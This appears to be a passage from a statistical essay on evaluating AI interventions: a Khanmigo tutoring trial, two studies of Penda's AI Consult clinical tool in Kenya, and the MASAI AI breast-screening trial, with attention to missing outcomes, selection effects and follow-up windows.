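Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a Stanford study of an AI literacy tutor in two districts. The provider advised at least 30 minutes a week, but pupils averaged between about two and ten minutes, and many didn't log on in most weeks. Those who logged on more often were more likely to be doing well already. Scoring only the pupils who reached 30 minutes would have excluded most of them and left a group that started out ahead. Reading scores didn't differ meaningfully between pupils who worked alone and those who had a person to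 encourage them. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the study doesn't show whether the tutor works.

### One AI tutor, two effects

Oreopoulos and Low report two effects from their two-year Khanmigo trial, one for everyone assigned and another for pupils who took part. They randomly chose which grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools would use Khan Academy with its AI tutor in daily remedial maths sessions. The outcome was a test the district gives all pupils, so a pupil who ignored the software still had a score. Of the pupils ever scheduled for the sessions, 8.7% never had the two consecutive scores needed for the analysis, and lacking those scores was unrelated to assignment.

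Pupils left the sessions once their maths was good enough, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis. By the last term, 40% of the pupils analysed were no longer in the sessions. Dropping them would have removed many of the tutor's successes.

Suppose that without the tutor, half of a class improves by 6 points and half by 2, and nobody reaches the 10 points needed to leave the sessions. With the tutor, the first half improves by 12 points and leaves, and the second half improves by 2. The tutor has raised the average improvement from 4 points to 7. Among pupils still in the sessions, however, the average is 2 with the tutor and 4 without it, so the tutor appears to do harm. Minimum-use rules usually make a product look more effective than it is, but a rule that kept only current participants would have the opposite effect here.

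When the analysis of the actual trial included only current participants, the tutor group had lower earlier scores than the control group, as expected from this argument. The estimated effect hardly changed.

Oreopoulos and Low instead estimate the effect on participants by dividing the effect on everyone assigned to the sessions by the share still in them.

| Effect in standard deviations | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
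|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Share still in the sessions | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect on participants | 0.024 | 0.142 | 0.089 |

The last row is calculated on the assumption that the programme affects pupils only while they are attending sessions. If earlier practice keeps helping pupils who have left, the implied effect is too high. The second-year figures are also the better of two noisy results, and the difference between the years could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

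In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, wants readers to focus on the 0.14, which he describes as the gain among pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. The researchers didn't calculate it that way, and a direct comparison of those pupils would have the selection problem just described. The 0.14 is still reasonable to report as an estimate of the effect of a full year of participation. But a district deciding whether to adopt the programme needs the effect on everyone assigned, because it can't stop pupils from improving and leaving.

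Khan makes a stronger point about the control group, which used other maths software in 14 of the 18 schools. The trial therefore measures the gain over those products, not over having no software. He also attributes the low use of Khanmigo partly to a design that waited for pupils to ask for help, and says Khan Academy has since redesigned the tool. In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. The full redesign goes further, but it came after the trial.

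Khan also told Chalkbeat that the results highlight how much motivation matters. If so, pupils who choose to practise a lot would probably do better than others with any software, which is a reason to distrust results for heavy users.

An evaluator can study heavier use without dropping any pupils by getting a whole group to practise more. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) describes a Khan Academy programme in India that protected weekly practice time and supervised pupils in class, which raised use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, or about 0.02 standard deviations per extra hour of practice. That is roughly three times the gain per hour in Tennessee, so the supervision and coordination with teachers may have helped pupils beyond increasing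 their practice time.

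## Two studies of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

In the Khanmigo trial, the school district tested every pupil, including those who ignored the tutor. Clinics have no such test, and patients often never report whether they recovered. Two studies of the same AI tool in Kenya therefore relied on telephone calls. The first reached fewer than 40% of patients. The second lacked outcomes for only about 1%, but so few patients had fared badly that even this small gap could change the result.

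### How AI Consult alerts clinicians

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship instead of a full medical degree. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit.

The first version, from 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The version in both studies runs in the background. Each time an officer fills in a field such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medication and moves on, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. Red marks a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then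 change the decision or keep it.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits with AI and 18,990 without it. These add up to 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849. Most of the researchers were from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study.

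A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, the AI group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

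About 86% of visits have no rating. The researchers picked the sample at random, so the ratings are missing completely at random and their absence does not bias the results.

A more serious problem is that the physicians judged notes rather than patients. By the end of the study, officers with AI wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If an officer always listens to a patient's chest but records it only after an alert, the alert improves the notes without improving the care. The measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at 22%, when GPT-4.1 rated the notes in place of the physicians. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because AI Consult had already pushed officers to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

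In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Neither group knew which plans were assisted. These results suggest that fewer errors in the notes are a weak substitute for knowing whether patients recovered.

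### What equal response rates show

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. In the rollout study, 38.5% of the AI group and 38.6% of the other group responded. Of those who did, 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Korom and colleagues treat this complete-case analysis as exploratory because so many outcomes are missing.

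The equal response rates show that AI made almost no difference to how many patients answered. This is somewhat reassuring, because patients didn't use the tool, so it could affect whether they answered mainly through their treatment. But as in the school example, two opposite effects can cancel out. Better treatment might keep some patients out of hospital, where they would have missed the call, but cure others so quickly that they saw no reason to answer.

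Equal rates also reveal nothing about the 61.5% who didn't answer. Suppose that among these patients, the share not feeling better was 0.3 percentage points higher with AI than without it. This would cancel the 0.5-point benefit among those who answered:

0.385 × (−0.5) + 0.615 × 0.3 ≈ 0.

The worst-case bounds run from 62 points in AI's favour to 61 points against it, so the data alone rule out almost nothing.

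Penda also counted unplanned return visits to its own clinics. The rate was 6.0% with AI and 6.2% without it. The confidence intervals are too narrow for these rates to be based only on patients who answered the telephone, so the figures presumably come from clinic records. This outcome avoids the problem of unanswered calls, but it counts a patient who goes to another clinic or stays home ill as a success.

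Not seeking care outside Penda is a poor sign that a patient was treated well. Patients prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek outside care (7.9%) than patients prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed, even if it was not justified.

### A trial that called patients every day

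The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reached far more of its patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and called again every day if nobody answered. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which officers had AI.

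The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. A patient counted as a failure if they returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event and decided whether it met the definition and was related to the original visit. A third member settled any remaining disagreement.

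The panel judged only reported events, so a patient with no reported event counted as a success. A missed diagnosis was therefore counted only if someone had discovered it.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this corresponds to a failure rate about 23% lower with AI. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect at 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

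### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts show 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients with AI, while the adjusted estimate is 5 fewer. Both calculations can be correct because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, and the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

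| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 = 3% | 16 of 400 = 4% |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 3 of 400 = 0.75% | 10 of 1,000 = 1% |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 = 2.4% | 26 of 1,400 = 1.9% |

AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most of the AI patients went to the clinic where failures are more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

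The trial's statistical model gives each clinic and each officer its own underlying failure rate, so that it doesn't attribute a difficult clinic's failures to AI. It also gives officers with unusually many patients less weight than the raw total does. A few busy officers with many failures could therefore raise the AI group's raw rate without changing the adjusted estimate much.

The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but the published tables don't give failures by clinic and group, so readers can't check how the reversal came about. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because the clinics averaged only about 12 failures each and the model used for those estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

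News coverage gave only the adjusted result. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Dividing the published counts gives an 8% increase.

### Ninety lost patients and 196 failures

The trial lost 61 patients from the group with AI and 29 from the group without it, together less than 1% of all patients. The researchers had planned for losses of 10%. They used a complete-case analysis and justified it by the small amount of missing data. The next table applies other rules to the lost patients, using the raw counts.

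| Counting rule | With AI | Without AI | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the lost patients | 102 of 4,693 | 94 of 4,654 | +1.5 |
| None of them failed | 102 of 4,754 | 94 of 4,683 | +1.4 |
| About one in five failed | 114 of 4,754 | 100 of 4,683 | +2.6 |
| All of them failed | 163 of 4,754 | 123 of 4,683 | +8.0 |
| Most favourable to AI | 102 of 4,754 | 123 of 4,683 | −4.8 |
| Least favourable to AI | 163 of 4,754 | 94 of 4,683 | +14.2 |

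The last two rows are the worst-case bounds. The AI group's failure rate lies between 0.48 percentage points below the control group's and 1.42 points above it. That range spans 19 failures per 1,000 patients, nearly four times the estimated benefit of 5 fewer failures per 1,000.

The bounds come from raw rates, so they can't be compared directly with the adjusted estimate. Depending on the lost patients' outcomes, the raw difference could be up to 6 per 1,000 lower or 13 per 1,000 higher. As a rough guide, applying the same shifts to the adjusted estimate would change it from 5 fewer failures per 1,000 to anything from 11 fewer to 8 more.

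According to a post on a World Bank blog, worst-case bounds can work well for a yes/no outcome with low attrition. This trial has both, but its bounds are still too wide to show whether AI helped. Their width depends only on the share of patients lost, while the possible benefit is small when few patients would otherwise fail. If half of all patients failed, a 23% reduction would be 11.5 percentage points, and a range 1.9 points wide would hardly matter. When events are rare, the number of lost patients (90 here) should be compared with the number of events (196), not with the size of the trial.

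Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A trial that large would have a narrower confidence interval, but the bounds that allow for missing outcomes would narrow only if it also lost a smaller share of its patients.

The extremes are implausible. Even if one in five lost patients failed in each group, about ten times the usual rate, the difference would change by only 1 per 1,000. So excluding the lost patients is probably harmless for the main outcome, unless patients left the two groups for different reasons.

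The unequal losses make that worth checking. If patients were independent of one another, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 61 patients lost in one group against 29 in the other. But the groups were spread so unevenly across clinics that one or two clinics with poor contact details could explain the gap. A breakdown of the 90 lost patients by clinic would help to settle this.

The result for serious events is easier to reverse. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. If four of the 61 patients lost from the AI group had died or gone to hospital, and none of the 29 lost from the control group had, the AI group would have the higher rate.

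### Patients and visits that the trial left out

The trial lost so few patients partly because it didn't enrol people who couldn't or wouldn't take follow-up calls. The researchers screened 17,626 patients and excluded 6,713 under their eligibility criteria, but they don't report how many of these they excluded over contact details.

This rule shouldn't bias the comparison, because research assistants applied it before the consultation, before the AI had given any advice. It does change the estimand to the effect on patients whom researchers can telephone. People without a phone are probably poorer and may find it harder to return when treatment fails. The benefit of AI could be larger for them, because a mistake does them more harm, or smaller, because they can't afford the extra tests it suggests.

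The trial also left out visits in which a patient saw several officers, but the paper describes these exclusions inconsistently. According to its flow chart, the researchers removed 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups, then another 254 who had seen several officers from the same group. The results section says the 254 were removed because their exposure to AI or their group might be misclassified, which is hard to understand if all their officers belonged to one group. According to the methods section, however, patients seen by an officer from the other group stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis. A separate per-protocol analysis was meant to leave such patients out, but it has only 33 fewer patients than the main analysis.

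These exclusions matter because a patient who sees a second officer may not have recovered. Sometimes the reason is only a change of shift, but the paper also mentions follow-up reviews. Of the 254 excluded patients, 130 were in the AI group and 124 in the control group. Treating their outcomes as unknown, along with those of the 90 lost patients, widens the bounds to between 31 fewer and 40 more failures per 1,000. The research assistants presumably telephoned the excluded patients too, so the researchers could remove most of that uncertainty by counting their actual outcomes.

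### Stopping at 14 days

The 14-day follow-up window gives every patient's treatment the same amount of time to fail, and the researchers chose it in advance. A month before enrolment began, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the plan, described the calls on days 3 and 14.

Two weeks is long enough to judge the outcome of many infections, and 60% of the patients had an infection or fever, but it is too short for conditions that do their damage slowly. Michigan Public reported that a Penda officer saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Without the alert, she says, he would have gone home. If his cold had then cleared up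 within two weeks, his visit would probably have counted as a success under the trial's rules. Finding such cases requires longer follow-up, which is why cancer screening trials follow participants for years.

Because of the window, the trial can also count good care as a failure. In the rollout study, officers with AI omitted patient education and a follow-up plan less often. Telling a mother to bring her child back if the fever persists may lead to a return visit, which counts as a failure, while a child who stays at home with the same fever may not be counted as one. If AI led to more advice of this kind, the trial understates its benefit.

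The callers kept trying until two weeks after the last patient's follow-up ended. A patient who enrolled on the first day could therefore get a call up to 16 weeks after the visit, compared with four weeks for a patient who enrolled on the last day. This gave the callers longer to reach early patients, who also had more time to forget what happened in the first two weeks after the visit.

### Advice that clinicians did not follow

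The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. All these patients stayed in the AI group under intention to treat, so the estimate includes cases in which officers ignored the advice.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients would fail without AI, and that 10 of those 20 set off a red alert. Following the advice fully prevents half of these failures, and following it partly prevents a quarter. If every officer followed it fully, AI would prevent 5 failures per 1,000 patients. With the trial's figures, it prevents

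10 × (0.195 × 0.5 + 0.573 × 0.25) = 2.4.

The advice is equally good in both cases, but the measured benefit is half as large in one as in the other. A clinic that expects its staff to behave like Penda's should use the 2.4, while a developer who wants to know how much could be gained from better training or design should use the 5, which comes from what the drug regulators' guideline terms the hypothetical strategy.

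Comparing patients whose officers followed the advice with those whose officers didn't wouldn't give the second figure. Officers may ignore an alert because the patient looks well, so ignoring advice could seem to lead to good outcomes. Dividing the effect by the share of cases in which officers followed the advice, as in the coding course, also works poorly here, because the tool can affect visits even when officers don't act on its advice. In the rollout study, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. The officers seem to have learned from earlier alerts, so the tool probably changed visits in which it gave no warning.

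The rollout study could count these alerts in both groups because the software also checked the control group's notes and recorded the colours without showing them. At first, the last alert of a visit was still red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% with AI and stayed at 40% without it. Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI in the first month and 13% lower afterwards. The measured benefit seems to depend on how hard a clinic works to get its staff to use the advice, though the tool also improved during the first month.

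The trial's panel judged about 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so following every alert wouldn't be ideal. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues reviewed the 2024 version of the tool in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records, and 67 of them reached the officer's final notes.

In the trial, however, the panel objected far more often to what officers did with the advice, judging their decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers ignored the advice in 232 cases. Even if the panel objected to all of those, it must also have objected to at least 484 of the 768 in which officers followed some or all of the advice. Officers who followed only part of it probably often left out something important.

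### Following up a random sample of those who didn't answer

In the rollout study, 24,327 patients didn't answer the day-8 call. Calling all of them every day would be expensive, but Penda could have used double sampling, choosing a few hundred at random and pursuing only those. The width of the worst-case bounds would then be

*m*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *m*₀(1 − *r*₀),

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the shares of patients in the AI and comparison groups who didn't answer the first call, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the shares of the follow-up samples whom Penda eventually reaches.

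| Share of the follow-up sample reached | Width of the bounds |
|---|---|
| No follow-up | 123 points |
| 75% | 31 points |
| 90% | 12 points |
| 99% | 1.2 points |

Suppose Penda picks 500 patients from each group and reaches 450 of them in each. Of those reached, 27 with AI and 31 without it say they weren't feeling better. Between 27 and 77 of the 500 AI patients were then not feeling better, depending on the 50 whom Penda couldn't reach. Combining this with the answers to the first call puts the rate for the whole AI group between 4.8% and 10.9%. The same steps give 5.5% to 11.6% for the comparison group. The AI group's rate could therefore be anywhere from 6.8 points lower to 5.5 points higher than the comparison group's.

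This would rule out a large benefit or harm but couldn't confirm a difference of half a point. Sampling error adds about 2 points in either direction, and reducing it enough would take several thousand patients per group. A larger sample doesn't narrow the bounds, so adding patients is worthwhile only if Penda can still reach nearly all of them.

Mortality estimates can be much too low when they leave out patients who lose contact with a clinic, as HIV programmes in Africa show. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* reports that a treatment programme in western Kenya had lost touch with 3,624 of its 8,977 adult patients. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of them and established whether 621 were alive. Using the patients they found to represent all those lost raised estimated one-year mortality from 1.7% to 9.2%. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*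 reports that tracing a tenth of lost patients in Zambia raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%.

Most of Penda's patients are much less ill, so a correction that large is unlikely. The Kenyan HIV figure is also incomplete, because the outreach workers never learned what had happened to 46% of the people they looked for. With 40% of all patients lost, the bounds are about 18 percentage points wide (0.40 × 0.46). The 9.2% depends on the assumption that the lost patients the workers found were like those they didn't find.

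Double sampling also requires late answers to match the ones patients would have given on time, which Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*. Penda's question fits this requirement poorly, because a patient who felt ill on day 8 may report having recovered by day 30. Events with a date, such as a hospital admission, are easier to establish afterwards. For patients who never answer the phone, *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) suggests that researchers can sometimes find the outcome in medical charts.

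## Breast screening with AI and the wait for missed cancers

A woman whose cancer was missed at breast screening usually feels well and believes her scan was clear. Researchers therefore can't rely on phoning patients to ask how they feel, as they could in the Kenyan trial, which followed patients for 14 days, so the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening followed women for two years. Its results favour AI, but the size of the benefit depends on cancers that may not have been found yet and on others that might never have caused illness.

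### Why a clear scan has no immediate answer

Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms. If radiologists see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer. A woman with a clear scan gets no biopsy. In MASAI, radiologists recalled about 2% of women, so nobody checked the result for the other 98%.

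Verification bias arises when a test's own result determines who gets the definitive check. Right after the last biopsy in MASAI, the only known cancers were those that screening had found, so sensitivity, the share of cancers that a test detects, would have been 100% in both groups. A complete-case analysis of women with a biopsy can't reveal missed cancers.

Studies that run AI on old scans have the same problem. Suppose AI flags the scans of 100 women, and radiologists had recalled only 40 of them at the time. If any of the other 60 had cancer, counting all 60 as false alarms makes the AI look worse than it is.

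The usual remedy is to follow all the women for a fixed period and count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. A woman with no diagnosis by then counts as free of cancer, although her outcome is strictly right-censored, like that of an open pull request.

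Some interval cancers grow after the scan or don't show up on it, so they aren't necessarily a radiologist's mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had clearly been missed, while 19 of the scans showed no sign of cancer even in hindsight.

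### How MASAI used AI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at the trial's four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out, as Jampel (2025) reports in *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to AI-supported or standard screening and later excluded 19, which left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

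Two radiologists read every scan in the control group. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Under the plan in the trial's registration, about 10% of scans would get two readings, and radiologists would recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. MedPath reproduces the registration in *A Randomized, Single-blinded, Controlled Trial on the Efficacy of Mammography Screening*.

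An interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group.

The difference in detection became clearer in the full trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 people screened. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. False alarms were about equally common, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

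These results show that AI helped radiologists find more cancers with less work, but not how many cancers each group missed. Missed cancers were a particular concern because most scans in the AI group had only one reader.

### Calculating sensitivity from the counts

By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers:

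with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8%.

The difference of 6.7 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.031). It comes from invasive cancers, which have grown into the surrounding tissue. Sensitivity for these was 270 ÷ 345 = 78% with AI and 217 ÷ 306 = 71% without it. For *in situ* cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, sensitivity was about 91% with AI and 92% without it.

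Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups. Missed cancers hardly affect this figure, because more than 50,000 women in each group had no cancer diagnosis.

### Why 12% fewer interval cancers proves less than it seems

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, which gives the widely reported fall of 12%.

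MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20% because they were willing to weigh some extra interval cancers against a lower workload. AI would pass if the trial ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than without it, or above about 2.1 per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed because the upper end was below 1.20.

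The same interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers with AI to an 18% increase. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

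Some coverage nevertheless treated the fall as established. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it a clinically relevant improvement. The fall may well be real, since AI found more cancers at screening and the interval cancers in the AI group were less often large or aggressive. But at the same two rates, a trial would need about five times as many women to make the difference statistically significant.

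England is starting a trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The NHS normally screens women every three years, so counting interval cancers over a full round would take until about 2032.

MASAI also passed only narrowly. With 84 interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group instead of 82, AI would have failed the test, because the upper end of the confidence interval would have been 1.21. That figure comes from a standard approximation, which reproduces the published interval.

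### Cancers that would never have caused illness

Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else before noticing them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. The woman may then have surgery or other treatment she didn't need, but the evaluator counts the detection as a success for screening.

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, but after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference of 65. Part of it is probably due to cancers not yet found in the control group, and part may be due to overdiagnosis in the AI group.

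Sensitivity changes a great deal depending on which explanation is right.

| Assumption | With AI | Without AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 338 of 420 = 80.5% | 262 of 355 = 73.8% | 6.7 |
| The 23 extra *in situ* cancers were overdiagnosed | 315 of 397 = 79.3% | 262 of 355 = 73.8% | 5.5 |
| All 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed | 262 of 344 = 76.2% | 262 of 355 = 73.8% | 2.4 |
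| The control group has 65 cancers still to surface | 338 of 420 = 80.5% | 262 of 420 = 62.4% | 18.1 |

In the third row, the number of useful detections is the same in both groups. The remaining 2.4 points come entirely from the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers, which could be due to chance. The significant result for sensitivity therefore depends on at least some of the extra cancers being worth finding.

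*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Cancers that would never have grown can also look like this, so the type of cancer is more informative. About half of the extra *in situ* cancers were high-grade, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 21 were of the more aggressive subtypes. It is therefore unlikely that all 76 extra cancers were harmless, but the trial wasn't designed to measure how many were.

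The next screening round could help show whether the 65 extra cancers in the AI group were found early or overdiagnosed. Suppose that round finds 300 cancers in the control group. If it finds only 235 in the AI group, AI probably found the extra cancers early. If it finds 300 there too, the extra cancers were either overdiagnosed or so slow-growing that they would have taken even longer to appear. The comparison is fair only if both groups get the same kind of screening in that round.

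### A shorter or longer follow-up window

Interval cancers become more common with time after a clear scan. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) reports 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. If MASAI's interval cancers followed this pattern, and the ratio between its groups stayed the same, the length of the follow-up window would have changed the results as follows.

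| Follow-up window | Interval cancers, with and without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Sensitivity without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 27 and 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Two years (actual) | 82 and 93 | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Three years | 142 and 161 | 70% | 62% |

The radiologists' work is identical in all three rows. A one-year window makes screening look excellent because most missed cancers haven't caused symptoms yet. A three-year window includes more of them, but also more tumours that weren't there when the radiologists looked. This makes it hard to compare sensitivities from programmes with different windows. Comparing groups within one trial is safer because both have the same window.

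A three-year window also wouldn't work in Sweden, where programmes invite women back after 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is higher. The next screening ends the count of interval cancers. If radiologists miss a small tumour and find it at the next screening, it doesn't count as an interval cancer, and the first scan still counts as correctly clear. This makes sensitivity look too high in both groups. The rule is common. *Evaluation of Adjunctive Ultrasonography for Breast Cancer Detection*, a secondary analysis of a Japanese trial, also left out cancers found in the second round.

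Women's behaviour can affect whether a cancer is counted as an interval cancer or a screen-detected one. In the NHS data, interval cancers became less common in the last three months before the next screening was due. Bennett and colleagues suggest that some clinics screened women early, or that women who had noticed symptoms waited for their screening appointment instead of seeing a doctor.

In principle, double sampling could shorten the wait. A trial could offer MRI scans to a random sample of women with clear mammograms. But if the scans found cancers at about the same rate as interval cancers appear, 5,000 scans would find only about nine, and some of those might be overdiagnosed too.

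### Registries, moves and missed appointments

Evaluators usually find interval cancers by matching screening records with a cancer registry, so if a cancer is missing from the registry, the woman's clear scan is counted as correct. Bennett and colleagues found that three-year interval cancer rates varied between regions from 2.28 to 3.79 per 1,000 women, and attributed some of the low rates to poor exchange of data with registries. A region's screening can therefore look better than it is because some of the cancers it missed were never identified.

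Studies can easily lose track of women who move. *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme* estimates that matching records region by region missed about 4% of interval cancers, because some women were diagnosed and treated elsewhere. A Finnish study, *Association of symptoms and interval breast cancers in the mammography-screening programme*, stopped following women when they emigrated or died, so it did not count the years afterwards as free of cancer.

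If MASAI had missed 4% of interval cancers in each group, sensitivity would fall to about 79.8% with AI and 73.0% without it, and the ratio of 0.88 would not change. Equal losses are plausible because women had no reason to move away on account of AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that the women notice no difference. The researchers also planned to allow six months after the two-year follow-up for late reports. Still, 4% is three or four cancers per group, and two unrecorded cancers in the AI group, with none in the control group, would be enough to change the non-inferiority result.

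Recalled women who don't attend their follow-up tests are another source of missing outcomes. MASAI's published counts have no separate category for them. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group, which equals the 338 cancers plus the 772 false alarms, and the control group's 1,027 recalls add up the same way. Any recalled woman who missed her tests must therefore have been counted as a cancer or a false alarm, or left out of the recall count.

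If the tests after a recall fail to diagnose a woman's cancer and she is diagnosed a year later, the Dutch programme counts it as an interval cancer. That describes the programme correctly, because screening didn't lead to an early diagnosis. But the cancer then also counts as a miss by the radiologists and the AI, even though they had noticed it. In a trial that passed so narrowly, even a few such cases could matter.

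### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

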